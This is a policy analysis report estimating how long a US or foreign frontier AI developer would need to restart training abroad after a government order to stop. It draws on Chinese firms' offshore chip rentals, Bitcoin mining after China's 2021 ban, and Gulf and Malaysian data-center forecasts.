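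Suppose Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW in early 2028 and OpenAI uses all of it with US approval. Then suppose the US government orders OpenAI to stop training in the United States. OpenAI wouldn't have to export any chips, because the data center's chips would already be in Abu Dhabi. If it had been serving customers from there, copies of its finished models would be there too.

OpenAI would also find it easier to start in secret. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of staff. With the chips already abroad, OpenAI would mainly have to send data. A half-finished training run for a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up about 160 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that in a day and a half, though the training data would take longer.

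The secret probably wouldn't last for a whole training run. Oracle, which is due to help operate the site, would notice when the machines switched from inference to training. Suppliers may also report what they see. According to Rozenshtein, the company that warned the government about Fable was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power.

A gigawatt would keep OpenAI competitive only briefly, unless the order also stopped its American rivals. OpenAI would still depend on companies that the US government has power over. The table gives rough guesses of how quickly the government could disrupt a training run that had already started abroad.

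| What the US could cut off | When the run would suffer | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation by a US cloud company | Within days | A local company takes over the site |
| Payments through international banks | Within weeks | Rent paid in advance, or credit from the host |
| Repairs, spare parts and software updates | Within months | A stock of spares, or fewer working chips |
| New chips | Probably after the run | None at this scale |

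The US government could stop OpenAI in Abu Dhabi most quickly by issuing an order to Oracle. A similar order would work at a site like Nusajaya, where the landlord is Singaporean, only if an American cloud company ran the chips.

Redwood Research argues that a company under US sanctions would struggle even to pay salaries, because almost every major bank wants to keep doing business in the United States. Renting 1 GW would cost about $2 billion a month at the rates used earlier. The Emirati government could lend OpenAI the money or let it pay later, and G42 could take over from Oracle. But these steps would require the UAE to defy Washington openly, which it would probably refuse to do.

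### Would the government want to stop a move?

Redwood Research cites the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative". It also points out that the United States has pressured even its allies, for example by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

Events since then support this premise. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about how the military could use its models, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable over a disputed security flaw. In August the administration also adopted a framework for releasing new models, which is "voluntary" in name only according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress. A company's departure would worry officials far more than the military dispute or the alleged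 security flaw.

Critics of the argument reply that the same administration has let Nvidia sell chips to China and has supported data centers in the Gulf. Redwood Research argues that a departure would be different because chip sales bring profits and jobs to the United States, they make other countries rely on American companies, and the government can restrict them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. These are good reasons to expect the government to oppose an open departure, but they don't show that it would oppose an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi, which also brings profits home and spreads American technology.

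Another objection is that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using data centers in the United States. This might help a company that disliked American politics, but not one under an order to stop training, because the government could still reach the chips. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, thinks Washington could easily restrict a newly foreign company's access to American computing. He adds that Europe couldn't replace it. Europe's public AI supercomputers have about 57,000 chips, while a single Amazon project was due to give Anthropic around a million of Amazon's own chips.

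Staff could also leave without the company. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind have gone to the French developer Mistral, and the US government didn't stop them. Redwood Research thinks people who leave can't compete with their former companies using only what they remember. A group of senior researchers could still start training abroad if a rich host gave them chips, but they would begin without their old models and code.

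Old chips lose their value quickly, but the EAR apply to their replacements too, so a developer that needs new chips every year or two is easier for Washington to control. This weakens some critics' argument that the location of today's chips will hardly matter in two years because developers will have replaced them with new ones made mostly in Asia.

Another argument also supports Redwood Research's conclusion. Any country rich enough to host a frontier developer may depend too much on the United States, China or the European Union to protect the developer from them. A developer with an extremely powerful model could make its host strong enough to do so, but the US government would then have a strong reason to seize the model before it left the country.

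### Where the argument fails

The argument applies only to American companies. The United States can restrict a Chinese or French developer's access to chips and dollars, but it can't order the developer's staff to stop work. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, stopping American developers from moving would delay frontier training abroad but wouldn't prevent it.

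Stopping a move also depends on the president opposing it. The EAR and IEEPA allow the executive branch to act but don't require it to. If Congress or a court stopped a developer's training and the president disagreed, the White House could decline to use either power, and could even approve chip exports to a new site abroad.

Courts could also block the government from stopping a move, though probably not quickly. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. In April an appeals court refused to pause the supply chain label. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails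 for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a district judge ruled for Anthropic in late August, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. The judge called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Six months passed between the government's first action and the ruling, which is longer than a 140-day training run.

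An early ruling for a departing developer could matter more than a final one. If a judge paused an order blocking the move for even a few weeks, the developer could send its weights abroad and pay its rent in advance. The government couldn't recall those copies even if it won on appeal.

The argument is weakest when a company shifts abroad gradually, without ever appearing to leave. Redwood Research expects that moving staff and data centers this way would also provoke a backlash, but so far the government has done more to encourage such a shift than to stop it. President Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, and BIS exempted eight American companies from chip licensing in the UAE. Redwood Research cites the AI Diffusion Rule as evidence of political will, but the Trump administration dropped the rule.

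Leicht recommends that America's allies attract its developers gradually. He argues that allies should keep Washington informed and invite developers to put a sizable minority of their computing and business in allied countries, because a public attempt to lure a developer away would provoke retaliation. A developer that accepted would still be an American company and have to obey American orders, but it would have chips abroad years before it had any reason to leave. To prevent that, the US government would have to turn down foreign data centers while they still looked like ordinary business expansion.

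## How fast have computing projects moved abroad before?

Chinese AI developers have needed at least two months to prepare for training on a few thousand rented chips abroad, and more than a year to arrange a cluster of tens of thousands. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, worldwide mining recovered in about six months, partly because some miners had never left China.

### Chinese developers were abroad before the April 2025 restriction

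In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weakened H100 that Nvidia sold only in China. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Two people with direct knowledge said training abroad had risen steadily since April.

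So the increase took at most seven months, but the companies were already using data centers abroad. ByteDance had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. When the restriction came, Alibaba already ran data centers in 13 countries outside China, and ByteDance had sites in Southeast Asia and Europe, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*.

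Alibaba's preparations may go back to 2022. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* reports that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Huang months before the first US controls on advanced chips took effect. Huang later founded Megaspeed, the Singapore chip rental company mentioned earlier. The April restriction therefore sped up a move that had already begun, so Alibaba's case doesn't show how long a company with no foreign operations would need.

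DeepSeek stayed in China. It had bought many Nvidia chips before the US export bans, and Huawei engineers were working at its headquarters to help it use Chinese chips.

### Renting chips that were already installed

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025), gives the most detailed account of a single move. In early March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese developer flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, or around 2,400 chips if each server had the usual eight. By mid-June the engineers were back in China with the results, including the new model's parameters.

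Before the trip, the Chinese company's engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, even though the company had used the same data center in July 2024. That is longer than the two to six weeks estimated earlier for OpenAI to restart in Abu Dhabi.

Part of the difference comes from how the company worked. Its engineers expected trouble making major changes once the data had left China, so they had to get nearly everything right in advance. They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months, which implies a connection of about 100 megabits per second or less. A frontier developer with the 10-gigabit connection assumed earlier could send the same data in under a day, so it could start sooner and fix problems along the way. However, it would have a much larger run to set up.

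The company first signed its lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. In late 2024, as Nvidia and its vendors checked more closely who was using their chips, the data center asked it to use a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent company. A halted American developer could try the same thing, but hiding 600,000 chips behind a small local company would be much harder than hiding 2,400.

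Malaysia's government reacted only after the engineers had gone home. On June 19, officials were still checking whether a Chinese company had used Malaysian servers to get around US export rules (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). This supports the earlier point that a developer in Johor might start training before the government decided whether to intervene.

Huang and Lin also describe a Beijing firm that took over a lease for 200 servers in Malaysia, which the data center had set aside for an American cloud company. This is a small precedent for getting capacity that someone else expected to use, but it is little help in estimating the cost of persuading established tenants to leave.

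### Clusters bought for Chinese tenants

For larger clusters, someone usually had to buy the chips first. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison ordered 2,304 Blackwell chips for about $100 million only after INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had signed a contract to use them. Indosat was installing them in Jakarta in October 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

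ByteDance's plans were much bigger. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani Cloud, the Malaysian company it leases from, would install 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance at a cost of about $2.5 billion. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. The first payments had reportedly been made, but the large cluster was still a plan 13 months after ByteDance's first lease with Aolani and 11 months after the H20 restriction.

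The table compares these clusters with the 600,000 H100-equivalents that a frontier run needs at the end of 2026. It assumes each rented server held eight H100s and counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.3 H100s, the ratio implied by the chip limits in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

| Tenant | Country | Chips | How the tenant got them | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
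| Unnamed developer | Malaysia | About 2,400 | Rented installed servers | 0.4% |
| Beijing technology firm | Malaysia | About 1,600 | Took over a lease | 0.3% |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,304 | Landlord bought them after it signed | 0.9% |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | Landlord was to buy them | 14% |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | Over 7,000 (under consideration) | Unclear | 3% |

A run that takes 140 days at a full-size site would take almost three years on ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster.

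Megaspeed may have operated on a larger scale. The company recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including deals with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). At the price Aolani expected to pay, that would buy about 190,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 70% of what a frontier run needs. But the total may count the same hardware twice, once when Megaspeed bought it and again when Megaspeed found a customer for it. The contracts don't show how many chips stayed in Southeast Asia or worked together at one site.

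Even Megaspeed took years to grow. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation that traced how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. Alibaba called the report groundless.

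Chinese companies have also built their own data centers in the region over the past two years. In 2026 Thailand approved a $24.8 billion ByteDance project, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 650 MW. But the project is for TikTok, so much of it may hold ordinary servers. The training that moved abroad in 2025 probably relied much more on leased data centers, since the Financial Times found that Chinese companies typically used facilities that others owned and operated.

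### How much the Chinese case shows about a halted developer

An American developer could also lease through local companies or take over a cluster that a landlord had ordered for someone else. It would also need to prepare its data and software. Already being a tenant abroad clearly helped the Chinese companies, and it would help OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

The Chinese developers were in a much easier legal position than an American developer would be under a US order to stop training. The H20 restriction came from a foreign government, and it only limited what they could buy. Their engineers could prepare a run in Beijing, supervise it in Malaysia and fly home afterward. If a US order covered work done inside the United States, an American developer's staff in California couldn't legally do the same, so the developer would have to move some of them abroad before it restarted training.

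Beijing wanted companies to use more Chinese chips, but it tolerated training abroad. Asia Times reported that when Washington said it would allow H200 sales to China, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. The main Chinese restriction on training abroad was a ban on taking private data out of the country, so developers could train general models in Malaysia but had to do any customization with a Chinese client's private data in China.

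Developers can also lose access to chips abroad quickly. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia within days of the United States limiting Chinese companies' remote access to chips in November 2026, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. By November 28, Nvidia had told server makers that it would temporarily stop shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, an industry insider told Yicai. If the suspension applies to every customer, an American developer would also have trouble getting new chips in those countries, even though it doesn't need a license.

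Moonshot had come to depend on such deals. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said the company had used Nvidia's GB300 systems in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models," according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot has since warned that losing foreign computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). A developer that moved abroad could similarly lose its site partway through a training run, which could delay it more than the move itself.

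### Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

Bitcoin miners are a closer comparison to a halted developer, because their own government ordered them to stop. Miners use specialized machines to guess answers to a mathematical puzzle, and they earn bitcoins for correct guesses. The network's total guessing rate, or hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

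China had the largest share of Bitcoin mining of any country, according to Forkast, before its government cracked down on mining in June 2021. The network's hashrate, or total computing rate, fell by about 70% to 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that it had almost recovered just under six months later, reaching 194 EH/s on December 21. In February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

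The Cambridge researchers estimate miners' locations from internet addresses collected by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the income. The table gives the main countries' hashrates, some of them calculated from the shares in the Cambridge data.

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 EH/s (35%) | 71.0 EH/s (38%) |
| China | About 0 | 39.6 EH/s (21%) |
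| Kazakhstan | 21.8 EH/s (18%) | 24.8 EH/s (13%) |
| Canada | 11.5 EH/s (10%) | 12.2 EH/s (6%) |
| Russia | 13.6 EH/s (11%) | 8.7 EH/s (5%) |
| Whole network | 121 EH/s | 188 EH/s |

The United States gained the most. Its hashrate grew by about 2 EH/s a month in the first half of 2021, and at that pace it would have reached about 41 EH/s by January 2022. It was actually 30 EH/s higher. That difference, equal to about 15% of the whole network's hashrate before the ban, roughly measures how much mining the ban pushed to the United States within seven months. Some of the added machines were probably new ones that would otherwise have gone to China.

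More than half of American cryptocurrency mining was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. The Cambridge researchers suggest that miners chose places with cheap electricity, available hosting space and favorable laws. So even though mining machines are easy to install, they went largely to places that had room for them.

Kazakhstan was a less reliable host. Its Bitcoin hashrate peaked in October 2021, about four months after China's crackdown on mining. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to suspend work, and the government raised taxes and began to act against unregistered miners. A 500 MW training site in a small electricity system could face similar problems.

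### Some miners never left

China's reported hashrate dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the network. Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many had kept mining in secret through foreign proxy services, which made their machines appear to be in other countries. Once they felt safer, they switched to Chinese proxies and reappeared in the data.

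The American figures fit this explanation. The US share fell from 35% in August to 27.7% in September, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. That is a drop of about 5 EH/s in the month when China reappeared in the data, so some of the mining attributed to the US in August may have been Chinese.

Hidden mining also makes it look as if more of the recovery came from machines moving abroad than did. China accounts for about 60% of the growth in the reported hashrate between August 2021 and January 2022. Some of the machines behind that growth had probably been running in China all along under foreign addresses, and others may have restarted there after a pause, so neither group moved abroad.

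The ban never ended mining in China. Four years later, China had about 14% of the network's hashrate, behind only the United States and Russia, according to a map by the mining company Luxor cited by Bitcoin News.

### How much the mining case shows about a halted developer

Miners can move in stages more easily than frontier developers because each mining machine works independently. A miner can ship a few hundred machines at a time and start earning as soon as the first batch has power and an ordinary internet connection. A developer that moved the first tenth of its chips would have only a tenth of the capacity it needed for a frontier run, and it would have to connect each later batch to a very fast shared network. It could avoid this problem by renting a site where enough chips are already installed and connected, but miners didn't need to find such a site.

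Miners in China hid by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites. A developer couldn't hide a 500 MW training run this way, though it might hide experiments that need only a few hundred chips.

The two governments' aims would also differ. China banned mining only within its borders, so a miner that moved to Texas no longer broke the ban. A government that considered a training run dangerous would want to stop it everywhere.

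### The range of times these cases support

A reasonable estimate for preparing and restarting with a few thousand chips is two to four months, based mainly on one company that already knew the data center. ByteDance's experience suggests that tens of thousands of chips would take more than a year if a landlord has to buy them. The mining figures suggest that a whole industry can move a substantial part of its equipment within about six months when the machines are simple and several countries have space for them.

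Two cases are weak evidence about much larger projects. The only well-documented AI training run in the Chinese case used less than half a percent of the chips that a frontier run needs today. Journalists are also more likely to learn of moves that succeed than of companies that looked for chips abroad and gave up, so the known times probably understate how long a typical attempt takes. However, a frontier developer might move faster than these companies did, because most of them weren't racing to restart after an order to stop, and it could spend far more to save a month.

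The earlier guess of three to nine months to buy out the tenants at Nusajaya falls within the range of two months to more than a year, but neither case included a buyout of that size, so the two cases are weak evidence for the guess.

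## How long would finding a foreign home take in 2026, 2028 and 2030?

At the end of 2026, a developer with no site abroad would need roughly three to nine months to restart frontier training in another country, if a host government let it in. It could take the same time in mid-2028, but only if Stargate UAE opens close to schedule. By mid-2030 the developer would more likely need two to three years, because frontier runs will probably be too large for any existing foreign site. A developer that already rents a large site abroad could restart within two to six weeks, while that site is still big enough.

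### Forecasts of capacity abroad

Forecasts for the Gulf start from very different totals. PwC, a consulting firm, uses a Gulf Data Centre Association count of 648 MW installed in the Gulf in 2024, or nearly 1 GW including sites then under construction. OGN, an oil and gas trade magazine, gives about 3 GW for the whole Middle East in 2025 and a forecast of around 6 GW for 2030, which is discounted for projects that never get built. Informa Connect, which runs industry conferences, cites a forecast that third-party capacity, the space that owners rent out, will rise from about 500 MW to 1.5 GW by 2030.

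The growth rates are much closer together, with every forecast showing capacity doubling or tripling by about 2030. MENA Startup Digest's *Gulf's Data Center Capacity Set to Triple* forecasts a rise from 1 GW to 3.3 GW within five years. Computer Weekly also forecasts a tripling and quotes an analyst at datacenterHawk, which sells market data. Many of these forecasters earn money from the industry, so they have some reason to be optimistic. Even so, OGN's forecast adds only 3 GW across the region, so it cannot include all 5 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus by 2030.

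The builder's own plan supports this. Khazna intends to add more than 1 GW by 2030, including sites in Saudi Arabia and Italy, according to Dayanand's *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*. If Stargate UAE counts toward that total, the plan includes little of the campus's other 4 GW.

For Saudi Arabia, the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal forecasts 1 GW of data centers of all kinds by 2030, according to Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026). That is the middle of the 0.5–1.5 GW range estimated earlier for Humain alone. The firm's main doubt is about financing, since even half of the announced projects would take up to $32 billion in debt, probably more than Saudi banks would lend by themselves. The property consultancy Knight Frank was more hopeful in W.Media's *Middle East’s data center landscape poised for “dramatic”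 growth*, expecting over half a gigawatt of new capacity in Riyadh before 2028.

The market research firm Arizton forecasts that Malaysia will reach 679 MW by 2031, according to Stan. But Johor alone had 1,110 MW running in mid-2026, so Arizton must be counting something narrower than total capacity, which makes its forecast hard to use.

Announced projects often stall. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counts 387 data center projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 that have not begun construction. Projects can also shrink. Oxagon's lowest early target, from a 2025 news report quoted in Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, was 300 MW for 2028, but the owners now expect 100 MW.

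These forecasts all cover whole countries or regions, but a developer moving a frontier run abroad needs one large site full of AI chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that doesn't sell data centers, is the only forecaster here that dates individual AI sites. For sites below the record size, such as Stargate UAE, it assumes that its dates are correct to within six months 80% of the time, and its computing estimates to within a factor of 1.5. The full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which it estimates for January 2028, could therefore easily arrive in mid-2028, even without any delay from the war.

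### Could the most powerful training site in 2029 be in the UAE?

The boldest forecast came from an unnamed US official, who suggested in 2025 that the most powerful AI training facility of 2029 could be in the UAE instead of the United States. The forecast was reasonable at the time. According to Just Security, the full 5 GW UAE campus could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, while the largest cluster then had 200,000 high-end chips.

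American plans have since caught up. At about 2.3 H100s per chip, 2.5 million B200s would equal 5.8 million H100s. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects nearly that much, 5.1 million H100-equivalents, at a single US site by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects another 4.2 million at OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, at about the same time.

Stargate UAE would have 2.0 million, 40% of the New Mexico figure. To overtake New Mexico during 2029, the UAE would have to add more than another gigawatt at the same location. Nobody has reported starting work on that extra capacity, and officials are considering spreading it over several sites.

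The American projects could be delayed too. OpenAI, for example, dropped a plan to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 GW and moved that capacity elsewhere. But for the official to be right, several large US sites would have to fall far behind while the UAE sped up during a war. The chance of that is probably well below one in ten.

### How to estimate the window

None of these forecasters estimates how long a relocation would take. The figures from here on are this report's own calculations, and several of the inputs are guesses explained in earlier sections.

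Let F be the computing capacity of the largest foreign site that a developer could obtain, and R the capacity that a frontier run needs. If F is at least as large as R, the developer has to rent the site or buy out its tenants. If F is smaller, the developer can build a new site, wait for someone else to finish one, or accept a slower run. It can seek permission while it looks for capacity, so only the longer of the two counts:

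relocation window = the longer of (time to get capacity, time to get permission) + moving and setup

The inputs are:

- **Moving and setup:** one to two months for a newcomer. The Chinese developer that trained in Malaysia needed more than eight weeks to prepare.
- **Buying out tenants:** two to seven months. The earlier range of three to nine months ran until training restarted, so it already included moving and setup.
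- **Building:** two to three years. Gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years, and a UAE site with permits and power would need 28 to 34 months during the war.
- **Permission:** about five weeks for an American company that applies to join the UAE's list of exempt chip buyers, and perhaps six months for an ordinary chip license. After the Gulf deals of May 2025, the Commerce Department took until November to approve the first large sales to G42 and Humain.

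A slower run is worth starting only if it can finish within 14 to 15 months, the theoretical limit mentioned earlier. Small sites become less useful over time because ordinary frontier runs are getting longer. At a full-size site, an ordinary run would take 140 days at the end of 2026, about six months in mid-2028 and nearly nine months in mid-2030. The smallest useful site therefore rises from 32% of R to 42%, and then to 60%.

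### Will any foreign site be large enough?

At the end of 2026 the largest candidate is Nusajaya in Johor, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents if its last four buildings have opened. After that, the UAE campus is the only foreign site in the Gulf or Asia with a dated schedule for a full gigawatt. Three cases cover what might happen to it:

- **On time:** Stargate UAE reaches 1 GW in January 2028. More buildings start opening there in mid-2028, at the pace Epoch AI expects for the first gigawatt, about 740 MW a year. The site would have about 2.5 GW in mid-2030. This is generous, since there is no firm schedule for anything beyond 1 GW.
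- **Delayed:** everything in Abu Dhabi opens a year later, with the first gigawatt arriving evenly through 2028. The site would have 0.6 GW in mid-2028 and 1.7 GW in mid-2030. For 2026, this case assumes that Nusajaya's last four buildings are late.
- **Dispersed:** only the first 200 MW stays at the original site, and the UAE builds the rest in separate 500 MW blocks. Nusajaya would still be the largest foreign site in mid-2028. By mid-2030 a new 500 MW block with the latest chips would be larger.

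The table gives F as a share of R, both measured in computing speed. As before, the computation in a frontier run grows each year by a factor of 2.5 in the low case, 3.3 in the middle case and 4.2 in the high case.

| Date | Growth of frontier runs | Smallest useful share | On time | Delayed | Dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | All cases | 32% | 97% | 47% | 97% |
| Mid-2028 | Low | 42% | 112% | 63% | 32% |
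| | Middle | 42% | 72% | 41% | 21% |
| | High | 42% | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| Mid-2030 | Low | 60% | 77% | 55% | 24% |
| | Middle | 60% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| | High | 60% | 13% | 9% | 4% |

At the end of 2026, developers have a usable foreign site in all three cases. In mid-2028, they have one if the UAE builds on time, or if it builds late and frontier training runs grow slowly. In mid-2030, they have one only if the UAE builds on time and training runs grow slowly.

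Other sites probably wouldn't change this. If Reliance finished all 3 GW at Jamnagar by mid-2030 and filled it with new chips, the site would have about half the compute a frontier run needs in the middle case, which is below the 60% limit. The largest foreign site outside the Gulf and Asia in Epoch AI's data is at Sines in Portugal. It should have about 470,000 H100-equivalents by late 2027, fewer than Nusajaya, and Microsoft is the user.

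In the middle case, a frontier run on a site that never changes takes 3.3 times as long each year. A run at Nusajaya would take 144 days at the end of 2026 and reach the limit of 14 to 15 months by about December 2027. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would then be useful from January 2028 until about the end of that year. If both sites keep to schedule, a developer would have a usable site abroad throughout 2027 and 2028.

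If Stargate UAE were a year late, the site would be close to the limit in the second half of 2028 and fall behind by the time it was complete. Its owners could make up some of the difference by installing newer chips than planned, provided they hadn't already bought the older ones.

These dates are less certain than they look. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data listed Nusajaya at 490,000 H100-equivalents instead of 584,000. At that size, a frontier run would already take 171 days at the end of 2026, and the site would stop qualifying around October 2027.

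### Estimates for four developers

The table uses the middle case for R and the on-time case for F. All times apply only if the host government agrees and the US government doesn't stop the developer by other means.

| Developer | End of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, defying an order, with no site abroad | 3–9 months | 3–9 months | 2–3 years | Host refuses under US pressure |
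| US, already a tenant abroad | 2–6 weeks | 2–6 weeks | 2–3 years, or 2–6 weeks for a smaller run | US orders to suppliers and banks |
| Chinese | At least 7 months | At least 7 months | 2–3 years | US license, probably refused |
| Based elsewhere | 3–9 months | 3–9 months | 2–3 years | Existing tenants |

The first row is the least likely to happen as written. A halted American developer has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of staying in Malaysia long enough to finish a run, and a similar chance of getting into the UAE. Otherwise there is no window to measure, because training either never restarts or restarts and then stops before the run is finished. In 2028 the developer would also have to get OpenAI to give up the Abu Dhabi site or persuade the Emirati government to take it back.

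The second row describes OpenAI. If the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is open at the end of 2026, a frontier run there would take about 11 months. In mid-2028, a run on the full gigawatt would take a little over eight months. These estimates are short because OpenAI would not have to search for a site. It would not need to ask for permission either if its lease allowed training.

A Chinese developer needs a license to rent American chips equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. If BIS took six months to decide, as it did with the Gulf approvals, and setup took another month or two, the developer would wait at least seven months. It couldn't avoid the wait by bringing Chinese-made chips, because China will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, according to an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

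A developer from France or Japan has the easiest legal position, since it isn't under a US order and can still rent installed chips in Malaysia. It may also have less need to move abroad. The Emirati investment company MGX and the French developer Mistral have planned a 1.4 GW data center in France, which would have more power than any site now planned for Johor could offer by 2028.

### Which assumption matters most?

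The next table starts with a developer based outside the United States and China that wants to move in mid-2028, then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Change | Relocation window | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Middle case, on time | 3–9 months | 8 months |
| Growth of R | Low | 3–9 months | 5 months |
| | High | 3–9 months | 12 months |
| War | One-year delay | 3–9 months at best | 15 months, at the limit |
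| Dispersal | Only 200 MW stays together | 2–3 years | Depends on the new site |
| Tenancy | Developer already rents the site | 2–6 weeks | 8 months |
| Permission | Takes a year | 13–14 months | 8 months |
| | Refused | No restart | None |

In 2028, dispersal lengthens the window more than a year of war damage and delays does, because a late campus is eventually completed, while separate blocks without fast links never form a frontier-scale site. A home government therefore has a stake in the UAE's current review. If the first gigawatt stays together, as the Reuters report in The Straits Times suggests, the dispersed case is too pessimistic for 2028, but it would still apply in 2030.

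Tenancy is the only input that cuts the window from months to weeks. It is also the input that outsiders know least about.

Slow approval lengthens the window only if it takes longer than the search for a site. A two-month approval would add no time to a five-month buyout, but a year-long approval would make the whole window a year long.

By 2030 the growth of R matters most. If the UAE is on time, the low case gives a window of three to nine months and a run of about 11 months. The middle case gives two to three years. The evidence leans toward the middle case or higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, which matches the low case. Epoch AI's newer estimate for the largest data center is 3.3 times a year, and most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 when it varied the data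 to allow for errors. It estimates that the computation used to train language models grows four to six times a year. These trends may not last until 2030, and a shortage of power or money would push growth toward the low case.

These estimates assume that the developer's rivals keep training. If the United States stopped every frontier developer at once, a 200 MW site could be enough to stay ahead of Chinese rivals, and the window in 2028 would be three to nine months even if the UAE dispersed its campus. The broadest halt would therefore leave the home government the least time.

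### What could a government do to lengthen the window?

**Keeping a minimum share of computing power at home** lengthens the search for foreign capacity because it keeps American companies from filling large sites abroad. Just Security suggests requiring the big cloud companies to keep a large proportion of their AI chips in the United States. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have done this through percentage limits, such as 7% for countries like the UAE.

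A percentage limit gets weaker as companies grow. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach nearly 11 GW by mid-2028, and a 7% limit would let the company put 0.75 GW in Abu Dhabi. The smallest useful site at that point is about 0.6 GW in the middle case. A limit on the size of any single foreign site would stay effective for longer, but it would have to rise more slowly than R.

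The rule's cost depends on whether companies can build as quickly at home. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States $543 million, so a rule that delayed 1 GW by a year would cost about $5.4 billion. Without a delay, the cost might be close to zero, because even a short war makes a UAE site slightly less valuable than an American one. The rule would also do nothing about foreign owners such as DayOne, and it would have to come early because buildings that open in 2028 are already under construction.

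**Conditions on chip approvals** lengthen the permission step only if they cover how the chips are used. Until July 2026, licenses for the UAE came with security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security, the new rule dropped them for G42, which leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Slower approvals for new chips wouldn't delay a developer that moved into a site already full of chips. Requiring BIS's consent before anyone used the chips for a training run above a certain size would delay it. BIS would need a way to check compliance, such as inspections or regular reports from the operator.

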